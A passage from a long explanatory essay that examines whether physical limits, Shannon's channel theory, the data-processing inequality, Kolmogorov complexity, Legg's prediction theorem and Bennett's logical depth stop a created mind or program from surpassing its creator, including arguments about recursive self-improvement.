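Neurons can't keep shrinking either. They produce signals by opening protein valves called ion channels, and heat sometimes opens these at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one random opening makes no difference, but in an axon only 150 to 200 nanometres wide, it can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

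The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who helped calculate these figures, expects diminishing returns from larger brains rather than a hard limit like the speed of light. These constraints apply to neurons. Evolution has to modify the parts that animals already have, whereas an engineer can start again with different materials.

### Measuring intelligence in physical units

Several researchers proposed physical measures of intelligence in 2026. If intelligence had a physical unit, physics might limit it directly, rather than through limits on operations and bits.

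Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures, both in bits per joule. *Epiplexity* per joule is how much an agent learns about the structure of its environment for each joule it uses. *Empowerment* per joule is how much control the agent's actions give it over what it later observes, again for each joule. For example, an agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of empowerment.

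At room temperature, Landauer's principle limits learning to about 3.5×10²⁰ bits per joule of heat, if the agent reuses its memory and the total counts the heat released by clearing it. If someone else supplies blank memory and the heat released by blanking it isn't counted, the agent can copy any number of bits into it while giving off almost no heat.

Real systems are far from this limit. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models from the Pythia family, one with 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with a billion. On a text of a billion tokens (words or parts of words), the larger model's better predictions save about 450 million bits. They estimate that training the larger model took 4.4 billion joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule. A text ten times as long would give a figure ten times as high, so the figure is useful only for comparing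 models on the same test.

This limits how many bits an agent can learn per joule, so doubling the agent's energy doubles the number it can learn.

Chattopadhyay's measure, which is higher when a system makes rare but valid outcomes more likely, doesn't divide by energy. If an outcome would happen with probability δ without the system, and the system raises this to p, its "lift" is (p − δ)/δ. Raising a one-in-a-million chance to one in two gives a lift of 499,999. Chattopadhyay proves that the lift is at most (α − 1)Φ, where Φ is the share of the rare valid outcomes that the system's internal model identifies, and α is the largest factor by which the system can multiply their probability. The proof assumes that the system doesn't raise the probability of outcomes its model misses. The bound limits intelligence as Chattopadhyay defines it, but it depends on the system's own model and its power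 to act.

Chattopadhyay gives passive matter a score of 0, OpenAI's language model GPT-5 about 6×10¹³, an expert human writer about 5×10¹⁴ and one idealised Maxwell's demon about 10³¹⁴⁶. The human score comes from an estimate that English has about 5×10²¹ meaningful short sentences, of which 10⁷ are exemplary. Someone choosing at random would produce an exemplary sentence once in 5×10¹⁴ attempts, and he assumes that the expert does so every time. This assumption gives the expert the highest possible score, because a probability can't exceed 1, so the comparison can't show whether a machine could be a better writer.

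*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026), a preprint from a biotechnology company, argues that a measure of intelligence should count only information that helps a system predict or control what matters to it. It defines useful structure as I(M; Z | H), the mutual information between the system's internal model M and the future conditions Z that affect its survival or goals, beyond what its past observations H already reveal. In the paper's toy example, an agent sees two bits, but only one determines the right action. An agent that learns the rule stores one useful bit. An agent that memorises every combination stores two bits, only one of which is useful, and an agent that remembers only the irrelevant bit stores no useful information.

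Djordjevic divides the gain in useful structure by the work a system dissipates while learning, so this measure also concerns efficiency. A fully trained system that has stopped learning scores zero, however capable it is. He therefore measures capability separately, as the average probability of success over a chosen set of environments. That average can't exceed 1, but only because it is a probability.

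### Benthall's argument and the distance to the ceiling

Some arguments against an intelligence explosion start from limits of this kind. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) examines a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If a system's effort rises in proportion to its intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may rise too, for example because the easiest improvements come first. If both rise in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate and there is no explosion.

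He then considers prediction, which he treats as an essential part of intelligence. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better prior beliefs, but Benthall argues that it can't improve these intelligently without evidence.
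- It can get better data. Benthall gives no upper bound for this, but the system has to get the data from its environment.

He concludes that self-modification alone offers too little room for an explosion, though he accepts that his argument isn't decisive.

Benthall's reasoning about long-run limits provides little evidence about the range just above human level. Perfect calculation is a ceiling, but he doesn't estimate how far below it people are. In his model of steady growth, intelligence has no ceiling and eventually passes any level, though its growth doesn't accelerate. His limits also apply to a system that modifies itself on fixed hardware, whereas someone building a new machine can give it faster hardware, different prior beliefs and more data.

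Physical limits allow far more computation than a brain performs. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle perform 10²⁵ times as many. How much intelligence that would add depends on the problem. For a planner that tries every combination of yes-or-no choices, each additional choice doubles the work, so 10²⁵ times as many operations would let it plan only 83 choices further ahead. A method that skips most of the combinations could extend the plan by more than that without faster hardware.

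## If perfect copying is the best case, can a creation know more than its creator?

The physical limits on speed and memory are the same whoever builds the machine. The argument from copying instead makes the creator's own intelligence the limit. It treats creation as a form of communication:

1. A creator passes its intelligence on to its creation as a message.
2. Noise can lose part of the message but can't add anything to it.
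3. A channel without errors delivers the whole message.
4. So the creation is at best the creator's equal.

This is an argument for the equality claim. If every real channel has some noise, it also seems to support the strict claim. Each creation would then fall slightly short of its creator, and a long line of them would decline, like photocopies of photocopies.

### Noise and channel capacity

Noise doesn't make decline inevitable. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, Claude Shannon worked out how much information a noisy channel can deliver. He imagined a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line delivers fewer than 990 bits a second, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If every received digit were a coin toss, half would still be right by luck, but the receiver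 would learn nothing. Shannon therefore subtracted the uncertainty that remains after a digit arrives. For a digit that is 99 per cent likely to be right, this is about 0.081 bits, so the line delivers 919 bits a second.

The *capacity* of a channel is the highest rate at which it can deliver information, over every possible way of using it:

C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)]

Here H(X) is the entropy of the input X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the receiver has the output Y. Their difference is the mutual information between input and output. Shannon's line has a capacity of about 0.919 bits per digit.

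Shannon's noisy-channel theorem states that at any rate below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as you like. This is surprising, because rarer errors would seem to need ever more repetition, until almost nothing new got through. Above capacity, the receiver's remaining uncertainty is at least as large as the excess. Shannon proved the theorem without constructing a good code. He considered every way of matching messages to long sequences of digits and showed that the average error rate of all these codes approaches zero as the sequences get longer, which means a good code exists because at least one must do as well as the average.

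A message of a million bits sent once over Shannon's line has about one chance in 10⁴³⁶⁵ of arriving intact. If the sender repeats each digit eleven times and the receiver takes the majority value of each group, the message arrives intact more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but this takes eleven million digits. By Shannon's theorem, a good enough code could achieve the same reliability for very long messages with about 1.1 digits per bit.

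One of Shannon's examples is a code due to Richard Hamming, which sends four message digits in a block of seven and can repair any single error:

1. The message digits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7.
2. The sender chooses the digit in position 4 so that positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 add up to an even number. Position 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and position 1 for positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The message 1011 becomes 0110011.
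3. Suppose noise flips the sixth digit, so that 0110001 arrives. The receiver adds up the same three groups and gets odd, odd and even.
4. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even gives 110, which is 6 in binary. The receiver flips the sixth digit back.

On the argument's own terms, a single perfect copy refutes the strict claim. Errors always remain possible, but with a good code nearly every copy is perfect.

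### One bit copied down a chain

Suppose a creator passes one bit to its creation, which passes it to its own creation, and so on, with a 1 per cent chance that the bit flips at each step. After n copies, the chance that the bit differs from the original is (1 − 0.98ⁿ)/2. This is 1 per cent after one copy, about 9 per cent after ten and about 32 per cent after fifty. The table gives the mutual information with the original, in bits, for plain copying and for a chain in which each generation receives several copies and passes on the majority value.

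| Copies | No correction | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.996 | more than 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.9999 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.9997 |

The correction has to happen in every generation. If three separate chains ran for fifty steps and the majority were taken only at the end, the result would carry about 0.21 bits. Cells avoid this loss by checking their DNA each time they copy it.

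The children's game of telephone has no correction, so only what every player passes on reaches the end. But *Uncharitable Summary*, a contribution to the forum LessWrong, objects that a listener in real life can usually ask again. Someone may also lose an insight, recover it later and write it down in a book. Shannon calculated how much extra information correction requires. On the line that loses 81 bits a second, an observer who sees both what was sent and what arrived can repair nearly all the errors through an extra channel carrying 81 bits a second.

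None of this raises the last copy above 1 bit. Correction only restores what the original contained, so it does not refute the equality claim.

### The data-processing inequality

The theorem behind the equality claim is the *data-processing inequality*. Let W be some set of facts about the world, A what the creator holds and B what the creation holds. They form a chain, W → A → B, if the creation gets everything it holds about W through the creator. Any other influence on B, such as random noise, must be independent of W once you know A. The inequality is then

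I(W; B) ≤ I(W; A).

In words, the creation holds no more information about the world than its creator does. The proof works out in two ways how much A and B together reveal about W:

1. You can learn A first and then B, so the total is I(W; A) + I(W; B | A). The second term is what B adds for someone who already knows A.
2. You can also learn B first and then A, so the total is I(W; B) + I(W; A | B).
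3. In a chain, B adds nothing for someone who knows A, so I(W; B | A) = 0. Therefore I(W; A) = I(W; B) + I(W; A | B).
4. Mutual information is never negative, so I(W; A) is at least as large as I(W; B).

The two are equal when the creation keeps all the information its creator had about W. The inequality doesn't limit B's entropy. The creation can add entropy by tossing a million coins of its own, but those tosses carry no information about W.

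Xie sums up the theorem in lecture notes for a Duke University course as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The blogger kronosapiens (2016) applies it to learning in *the problem of information*. There the chain runs from the world to measurements to your analysis, so the analysis can't contain more information about the world than the measurements did.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the same proof to language models trained on their own text. Their chain runs from an ability to the model, then to the model together with its generated text, and then to its successor. If neither generating the text nor training on it uses any outside signal about the ability, no successor holds more information about the ability than the first model did, whatever the training method.

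Perfect copying is also the best case when engineers choose pure imitation as a successor's goal, because that goal rewards nothing else. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a successor whose only goal is to predict its predecessor's output. Its average loss is the entropy of that output plus a penalty that grows as the two models' probabilities diverge. The penalty is zero only when the successor's probabilities match its predecessor's exactly.

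### Holloway's argument against superintelligence

Eric Holloway, who has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, used the inequality against superintelligence in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*. His target was Kurzweil's prediction that AI will improve itself indefinitely. He compares it to driving from Maryland towards the United Kingdom, where early progress tells you nothing about whether the road goes all the way. His argument runs as follows:

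1. Processing a dataset can't increase its information about anything.
2. AI is a form of processing, so more information requires more data.
3. If data are unlimited, the limit is how fast computers can process them.
4. That speed has grown mainly because transistors have shrunk, and they can't shrink forever.
5. So AI can't improve itself without limit.

The inequality supports only the second step, and in that step Holloway accepts that new data bring new information. An AI that gathers data can therefore come to hold more information than its makers gave it. The rest of his case depends on the size of transistors, which has nothing to do with information theory. He also overlooks that people can process more data by buying more chips. Even if every step were correct, the conclusion would be a version of the ceiling claim, not the equality claim.

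In Mind Matters' *Artificial intelligence is impossible* (2018), Holloway makes the stronger claim that no AI can reproduce human intelligence. He cites mathematician Leonid Levin's law that no combination of random and deterministic processing can increase mutual information, and says that every AI is such a combination. Human minds, he argues, can create mutual information, as the designer of a road sign does by making the sign match the road.

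The sign does carry information about the road, but that information came from somebody travelling the road or looking at a map, not from the designer's thinking. A machine with a camera and a printer could follow the road and produce the same sign. Levin's law limits what anyone can get by processing information they already have, and Holloway gives no reason why it should apply to a machine that looks at the road but not to a person who does.

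### Sources other than the creator

The inequality applies only if everything the creation learns about the world comes through its creator. Suppose the creator can tell how a distant coin has landed nine times in ten, which gives it 0.53 bits of information per toss. It then builds a machine with a better lens that is right 99 times in a hundred, so the machine gets 0.92 bits. The creator can use its knowledge of lenses to build this machine without knowing how the coin landed. A machine that can act could also turn the coin to heads itself and know the result without being told.

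Ashby (1956) drew the same conclusion about machines in general. If a designer builds a machine that can use information from its own experience, the machine can eventually show more design than the designer put into it. Ashby therefore considered the true designer to be both the person who built the machine and the environment that supplies its information, which makes the builder only part of what Descartes called the total cause.

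A line of creations may need little contact with the world to correct its inherited errors. Zenil and colleagues model each generation as a mixture of its predecessor's beliefs and the true probabilities. Suppose the first successor takes half of its mixture from the world, the next a third, the next a quarter, and so on. After 99 generations, only 1 per cent of the original error remains, although the 99th took only 1 per cent of its mixture from the world. For the error to keep shrinking towards zero, the sum of these shares must grow without limit. If the shares fall faster, such as a quarter, a ninth, then a sixteenth, about half of the original error always remains.

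A creation with several creators may know something that none of them knew. Suppose a coin has landed where neither of two parents can see it. One parent tosses a second coin and remembers the result. The other learns only whether the two coins match. Each parent alone has zero bits of information about the first coin, because heads and tails are still equally likely. A child who hears from both can work out how it landed, and so has 1 bit. The inequality still holds, but the limit is now the information the parents hold jointly. Alexander also makes an exception for parents who collaborate.

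### Holding information and using it

The copying argument also assumes that intelligence is the amount of information a mind holds about the world. Shannon's measure was not designed to measure intelligence. He noted that messages usually have meaning, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Someone who knows which of two wires is live has one bit of information, yet is better prepared to mend a lamp than someone who has memorized the 1,000 bits in a thousand coin tosses. A creator could therefore make a more competent successor while passing on less information.

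Even if the creation gets all its information from its creator, and all of that information is relevant, the argument holds only if the creator uses the information as well as its creation would. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster has three instruments that each predict the next day's weather correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. He writes down all three predictions but always follows the oldest instrument, so his forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time. His pupil, who sees only his notebook, follows the majority and is right almost 90 per cent of the time.

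The teacher's forecasts carry about 0.28 bits of information about the weather, the pupil's carry about 0.52, and the notebook carries about 0.59. The inequality limits the pupil to the information in the notebook, but she can still infer more from it than her teacher did. Xie's summary is therefore true of the best possible inference from some data, but a creator rarely draws that inference from everything it has.

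More time to think can have the same effect. In an example from Zenil and colleagues, a list has n places, exactly one of which contains a 1, and a learner can inspect only the first b of them. If the list has 1,024 places, knowing the position of the 1 provides 10 bits of information. A learner with time to inspect 512 places gets 5.5 bits on average, because it is equally likely to find the 1, which gives it 10 bits, or to narrow the search to the other 512 places, which gives it 1 bit. If it hands the list to a successor that works twice as fast, the successor gets all 10 bits in the same time. This breaks no law of information theory, because the list already contained those 10 bits. Zenil and colleagues are sceptical that language models can improve themselves by training on their own output, but they treat the inequality as an upper limit that can't determine which methods will work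 within it.

Some knowledge doesn't need to pass through a channel. Shannon points out that a machine calculating the digits of π has an entropy of zero, since its output involves no chance. Nobody has to transmit the digits, because a second machine could calculate them at the other end, though he adds that this may be impractical. A creation that calculates a billion more digits than its creator gains no information in Shannon's sense, but it can answer questions that its creator can't.

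Wang and colleagues proved that a closed loop can't gain information, and they also tested a nearly closed one. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. One copy wrote mathematics questions and another answered each question several times. They treated the most common answer as correct, without using an answer key, and trained both copies on the results. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.58 to 53.55 per cent.

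The loop wasn't perfectly closed, because it used a small outside model to judge how novel each round's text was. But R-Zero, an earlier loop without that model, still reached 48.94 per cent in the same comparison. Like the forecaster, the original model probably made poor use of the information it already held. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a related kind of training mainly taught models to favour reasoning they could already produce. The gains from such loops are also limited, and scores fell when training went on for too long.

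### A coin toss nobody has seen

The inequality still implies that a successor cannot have information about the world that it neither inherited from its creator nor gathered itself. Suppose a fair coin lands in a sealed box, and nothing outside the box depends on the result. The creator has zero bits of information about the result, and so does any successor that never opens the box. However fast that successor thinks, it will guess right only half the time.

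It is often hard to tell in advance which facts are like the sealed coin. In a discussion of *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, one participant argues that a model can't work out the properties of a newly discovered species of bacteria from first principles if nothing in its training data describes the species. Another replies that Charles Darwin saw an unusually shaped orchid and correctly inferred that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist to feed from it. The orchid's shape carried information about the moth, though other people could have looked at the same flower without drawing that conclusion. A bacterium that has left no such trace in the evidence has to be studied under a microscope.

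## Can a program write a program more complex than itself?

A program that runs without input can print an enormous amount of text, but the Kolmogorov complexity of the finished text is never much greater than the program's own. If every gain in intelligence required a gain in complexity, such a program could never write anything much more intelligent than itself.

### The basic bound

Suppose a program p runs without any input, prints the text of another program q and stops. Then

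K(q) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is a fixed number of bits that doesn't depend on p or q. To prove this, it is enough to find one program of that length that prints q:

1. Take the shortest program that prints the text of p. Its length is K(p).
2. Put a short instruction in front of it: "Run what follows, treat the output as a program, and run that too."
3. The combined program produces p and then runs it, so it prints q.
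4. Its length is K(p) + c, where c is the length of the instruction. The shortest program that prints q can't be longer than this.

A program can write a program more complex than itself, but by no more than c bits. People often leave out this constant. On the mailing list SL4, Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, listed arguments for and against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a program improves itself and the improved version does the same. One argument against it was that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can't output a machine of greater complexity, which is false if taken literally. McCabe (2008), in a reply with the same title, quotes a counterexample from Peter de Blanc. A machine contains a model number and makes a copy of itself with the number raised by one, and each copy does the same. This produces an endless line of different machines, but only finitely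 many machines are no more complex than machine 1, so the line must include a first machine that is more complex than machine 1. Its maker is no more complex than machine 1, and so has produced a machine more complex than itself.

The bound belongs with a more general law due to Levin, whose work Holloway cited against AI. The *algorithmic mutual information* of two strings is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

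which is the number of bits you save by describing them together. Two copies of a book share nearly all their information, and two unrelated lists of coin tosses share almost none. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, proved that for any computable procedure f,

I(f(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + c,

where c depends on f but not on x or y. He compares processing a string that has no information about y to "torturing an uninformed witness". If y is the output f(x) itself, the law says that K(f(x)) can exceed K(x) by at most a constant.

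This is the counterpart of the data-processing inequality for individual strings, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains. Randomness hardly helps, since according to *Algorithmic Statistics* the chance that a random process raises the mutual information by d bits is at most of the order of 2^(−d), or about one in a million for 20 bits. Levin announced such laws in 1974 without proofs, and Vereshchagin (2019) supplied a previously unpublished proof in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*.

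### Repeated self-improvement

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports Mahoney's proof of a limit on endless sequences of programs in which each program writes a successor that does better at some numerical goal. Over n rounds, complexity grows by at most the order of log n bits, which is much less than the c bits per round that the basic bound seems to allow. You can reproduce the nth program from just the first program and the number n, by running the first, then running its output, and so on until you reach the nth. The added complexity is therefore at most the number of bits it takes to specify n, plus a constant. The number one million has 20 binary digits, and a code that also marks where the number ends takes about 30 bits, so a million rounds of self-improvement add at most about 30 bits plus the constant.

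Yampolskiy concludes that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is right if knowledge means facts about the outside world, because Mahoney's programs never observe it. Mahoney wanted to reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems that use no outside information, which excludes human education and evolution. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which he conceded that his definitions don't distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program whose results improve with more running time. A million rounds of rewriting can thus count as one long computation, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how long a computation takes.

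### Legg's theorem on prediction

A limit on complexity restricts intelligence only if intelligence requires complexity. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that one very ambitious kind of prediction requires it. His predictors are programs with unlimited time and memory that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor *learns* a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

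Every predictor fails on some sequence. Suppose one guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last digit will repeat. To defeat it, write 1. It now guesses 1, so write 0, then 1, and so on. It will get every digit of 101010… wrong. The same trick works against any predictor p, and it leads to Legg's theorem:

1. Run p and write down the opposite of its guess.
2. Give p the sequence so far, write down the opposite of its next guess, and continue forever.
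3. A program that does this needs only p and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c.
4. If p learns every sequence with complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity greater than n, because p never learns it. So K(p) must be greater than n − c.

Here K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p.

Legg also showed that little more than n bits is enough. The predictor stores the number of programs with at most n bits that print endless sequences. It runs all the programs of that length side by side until that many have printed enough digits, then takes its next digit from one whose output matches the sequence so far. For n = 1,000, this takes about 1,021 bits plus a constant. But no program can calculate the stored number for every n, because such a program would make simple predictors as powerful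 as you like, which the theorem rules out.

### The combined argument

A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* pointed out that the basic bound and Legg's theorem can be combined. Let a predictor's *reach* be the largest n for which it learns every sequence with complexity up to n. If a program p writes a predictor q without input, q is at most a constant more complex than p. By Legg's theorem, the reach of q is at most a constant more than the complexity of q. So the reach of q can't be much greater than the complexity of p.

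This argument is valid, and it is the best case for the equality claim from Kolmogorov complexity. But it compares the creation's reach with the creator's complexity, while the equality claim is about the creator's reach. A program that contains the text of Legg's 1,021-bit predictor and only prints it is about as complex as the predictor, as the bound requires. The printing program makes no predictions, so the predictor it creates is far better at prediction than it is. The argument would establish the equality claim only for a creator whose reach was already close to its complexity.

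If anything a creation does counts as something its creator could do, the equality claim is true by definition. On this view, the printing program has the predictor's ability because it contains the predictor. Yampolskiy makes an argument of this type. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, rewrites its own code and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) compares such reasoning to concluding that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

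Anton, who posts on Twitter as @atroyn, gave an informal version of the complexity argument, which *Contra Anton* quotes:

1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world more accurately, so it must be more complex.
4. Recursive self-improvement requires a program to write a more intelligent program, which would have to be more complex than its author.
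5. No program can do this, so recursive self-improvement is impossible.

The third step is the weakest, though the last also leaves out the constant. Legg's theorem says that learning *every* sequence up to some complexity takes a complex program, but Anton's argument requires this to hold for any gain in accuracy. He argues that if a simpler program predicted as well as the original, the original's complexity wouldn't be the minimum for that level of intelligence. But a program's complexity is the length of the shortest program that behaves exactly as it does, mistakes included, so a simpler program can predict better by behaving differently.

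### Complex programs that predict badly

Another commenter on *Contra Anton* imagined two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program is simpler and more accurate. Adding several megabytes of false data to either program would make it more complex and less accurate.

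The post makes the same point about reasoning in general. A short program can specify, at least in outline, an ideal method for updating beliefs on evidence, but a flawed reasoner may need a much longer description because it has to cover every peculiar way the reasoner goes wrong.

Yudkowsky discusses a version of the argument about the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No program can answer this correctly for all programs much more complex than itself. But making a program more complex doesn't necessarily let it answer more of these questions, since adding random bits would increase its complexity without improving its answers.

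Less universal prediction does not always require a complex program either. Legg notes that a program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million coin tosses and then continues with zeros forever. A program of a few lines can find a repeating block of any length, however complex the block. The sequence in Legg's proof is a special case because it is constructed from the predictor's own code to contradict every guess. An opponent with a copy of the code could produce such a sequence, but there is no reason to expect the weather to produce one.

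### How far real programs are from the limit

Some commenters thought that Anton meant his original program to be the simplest one that predicts the world as well as it does. In that case, any better predictor would have to be at least as complex. Even then, there is no contradiction, because under the basic bound the original can still write a program up to c bits more complex than itself. The original may also improve itself without changing its complexity. The simplest good predictor could be a program that searches for better prediction methods and uses the ones it finds, which most people would call self-improvement.

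Hardly any real program is the simplest of its kind, and the first version of a self-improving AI, written by people, probably wouldn't be either. Yudkowsky writes that a Turing machine with 500 states might in principle solve the halting problem for all machines with up to about 500 states, but that he would "drop dead of shock" if one could do it for all machines with up to 50. His doubt is a judgement, not a theorem, but it fits how Legg's efficient predictor works. To get close to the theoretical limit, a program has to contain numbers that no general method can calculate.

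### Running time

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run. Suppose a program improves with practice, as the game-playing system AlphaZero does by playing against itself, and we add the instruction "run 10²⁰ steps". At a billion steps a second, those steps would take about 3,200 years. But the number 10²⁰ has only 67 binary digits, so by this measure the program before training and the program after it differ by less than 70 bits.

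Adding hardware has just as little effect on complexity, because the instruction to run a billion copies of something takes about 30 bits. McCabe observes that a billion personal computers can do far more work than one, but their complexity is probably within a few orders of magnitude of a single computer's.

The objection about time affects the basic bound but not Legg's theorem. Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count the time or memory a predictor needs for each guess, so powerful predictors are complex in that sense too. The basic bound changes under these measures because a creator may take much longer to build a creation than the creation takes to respond.

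For example, a short program could work out the best move in every chess position with five pieces or fewer, save the results in a table and write a player that looks up its moves there. The rules of chess determine the whole table, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But as far as anyone knows, a program that plays equally well and equally fast would need a great deal of stored information. The player is therefore much more complex than the program that wrote it, if complexity is measured by the shortest program that can match its speed.

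Levin's article defines a measure called Kt, which is the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time. One extra bit of Kt can therefore represent a doubling of the running time. Even 10²⁰ steps add only about 66 bits, so two programs with similar Kt scores may differ enormously in running time.

### A civilisation in 400 bits

Yudkowsky's best-known example combines these replies. He imagines a 400-bit program running on a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The program simulates a universe from a few simple laws. Life appears on some planet and evolves intelligence, and its descendants do science, build computers and spread between galaxies. By the basic bound, the complete history of this civilisation has a complexity of about 400 bits. The human programmer is far more complex, because specifying one particular brain among all possible brains takes many more bits.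 Yet the civilisation would be much better at solving problems than the programmer.

Nobody knows whether a 400-bit program could do this. Yudkowsky's guess that the laws of our universe would fit into about 500 bits makes it plausible but doesn't prove it. A more technical difficulty is that a part can be more complex than the whole. To print one mind from the simulated universe, a program must also specify where that mind is, and in a large enough universe the address may take more bits than a description of the mind.

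A simple rule can replace the address, however. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a program simulates 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth. They compete for a fixed number of generations, and the program prints the winner. Under the basic bound, the winner's complexity can't be much greater than the program's, however intricate the organism is. The bound doesn't stop the winner from being more capable than anything the programmer could have designed by hand. The simulation would take an immense amount of computing, which physics limits but the bound doesn't.

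Some limit remains even with unlimited computing. The *Busy Beaver problem* is to find the longest time a Turing machine with a given number of states can run before it stops, excluding machines that never stop. Yudkowsky argues that a self-improving mind without sensory input shouldn't be able to solve this problem for 100 states, even if it becomes as capable as the simulated civilisation. This supports a version of the ceiling claim in which the ceiling is very far above human ability.

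### Input from outside

If a program receives an input x, the bound becomes K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c. McCabe thinks this makes the issue irrelevant for real machines, since they take in data of huge complexity. A camera that records one megabyte of unpredictable detail raises the limit by up to eight million bits, while a million rounds of self-improvement without input raise it by about 30 bits.

Raising the limit doesn't necessarily make a program more intelligent, and much of that megabyte may be useless noise. Yudkowsky also doubts that observation is necessary for learning mathematics. With enough memory, a closed program could simulate every experience it might have had and its own reaction to each one. It could learn where it was in the universe by looking at the real stars, but any theorem it could learn that way, it could also learn from the simulations. If he is right, a program without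 input can't learn particular facts, such as how the coin in the sealed box landed, but it can still become a better mathematician.

His argument again assumes unlimited computing power. A real machine can learn a proof from a textbook much faster than it could generate all possible textbooks and pick out the sound ones.

### Logical depth and the slow-growth law

A page of coin tosses has higher Kolmogorov complexity than a page of perfect chess moves. Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth* to measure the work that goes into an object. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes an early description of a deep structure as "superficially random but subtly redundant". More recent measures such as epiplexity also account for limited computing time.

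In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than necessary. He treats programs as possible explanations of an object. A program with 50 unnecessary bits is like a theory with 50 bits of arbitrary assumptions, so a deep object has no quick explanation without many such assumptions.

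A trillion zeros and a trillion coin tosses are both shallow for their length, because a program close to the shortest possible prints each one quickly. The chess table is probably deep, because the short program that calculates it is slow and a fast program that contains the table is far longer. It is hard to be certain, because someone may discover a quick way to calculate the moves. Bennett acknowledges that proving an object deep can take an exponential amount of work and that nobody can prove an object shallow.

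Under the *slow-growth law* for depth, a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one. If x is shallow, some fast program with few unnecessary bits prints it. Adding a short, fast procedure that turns x into y gives a program that prints y, is still fast, and still has few unnecessary bits, so y is also shallow. A fast random process can produce a deep object only with low probability. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof than earlier ones.

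The law limits how fast depth can increase, and it contains no term for the creator's depth. Bennett's 1988 summary, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), states that a process can make deep objects from shallow ones if it has enough time. A shallow creator can therefore make a deep object.

The slow-growth law also allows fast copying. Bennett compares two flasks of sterile nutrient solution. If someone adds a single bacterium to one, that flask soon fills with bacteria. The second law of thermodynamics would allow bacteria to appear in the other flask too, but the slow-growth law makes their sudden appearance extremely unlikely. The single bacterium already contains the results of billions of years of evolution, and the growth that follows hardly adds to its depth. A deep creator can likewise pass on its depth quickly, but adding much more takes time.

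Bennett also imagines an Earth where the output of a short program that imitates chance replaces every chance event in its history. Its plants and animals would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as ours. A finite system that follows fixed laws must eventually repeat a state, so its depth can grow for at most a time exponential in its size.

Depth doesn't measure intelligence either, since a DNA molecule is deep but can't think. Bennett's idea of a *wise* object comes closer. A wise object is deep and makes many other deep objects quick to produce. One example is a table of which programs eventually stop. The number called Chaitin's omega contains the same answers in exponentially less space, but extracting them takes so long that Bennett classes it as shallow.

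## Can a designer surpass itself if it must understand and trust what it designs?

A program can print a more capable program without understanding it, which gives creators a lot of room under the limits on complexity. Alexander's argument considers only designers that understand and trust what they create. For these designers, he proves the strict claim that the creation must be less intelligent than its designer, on one measure of intelligence.

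### A ladder of programs

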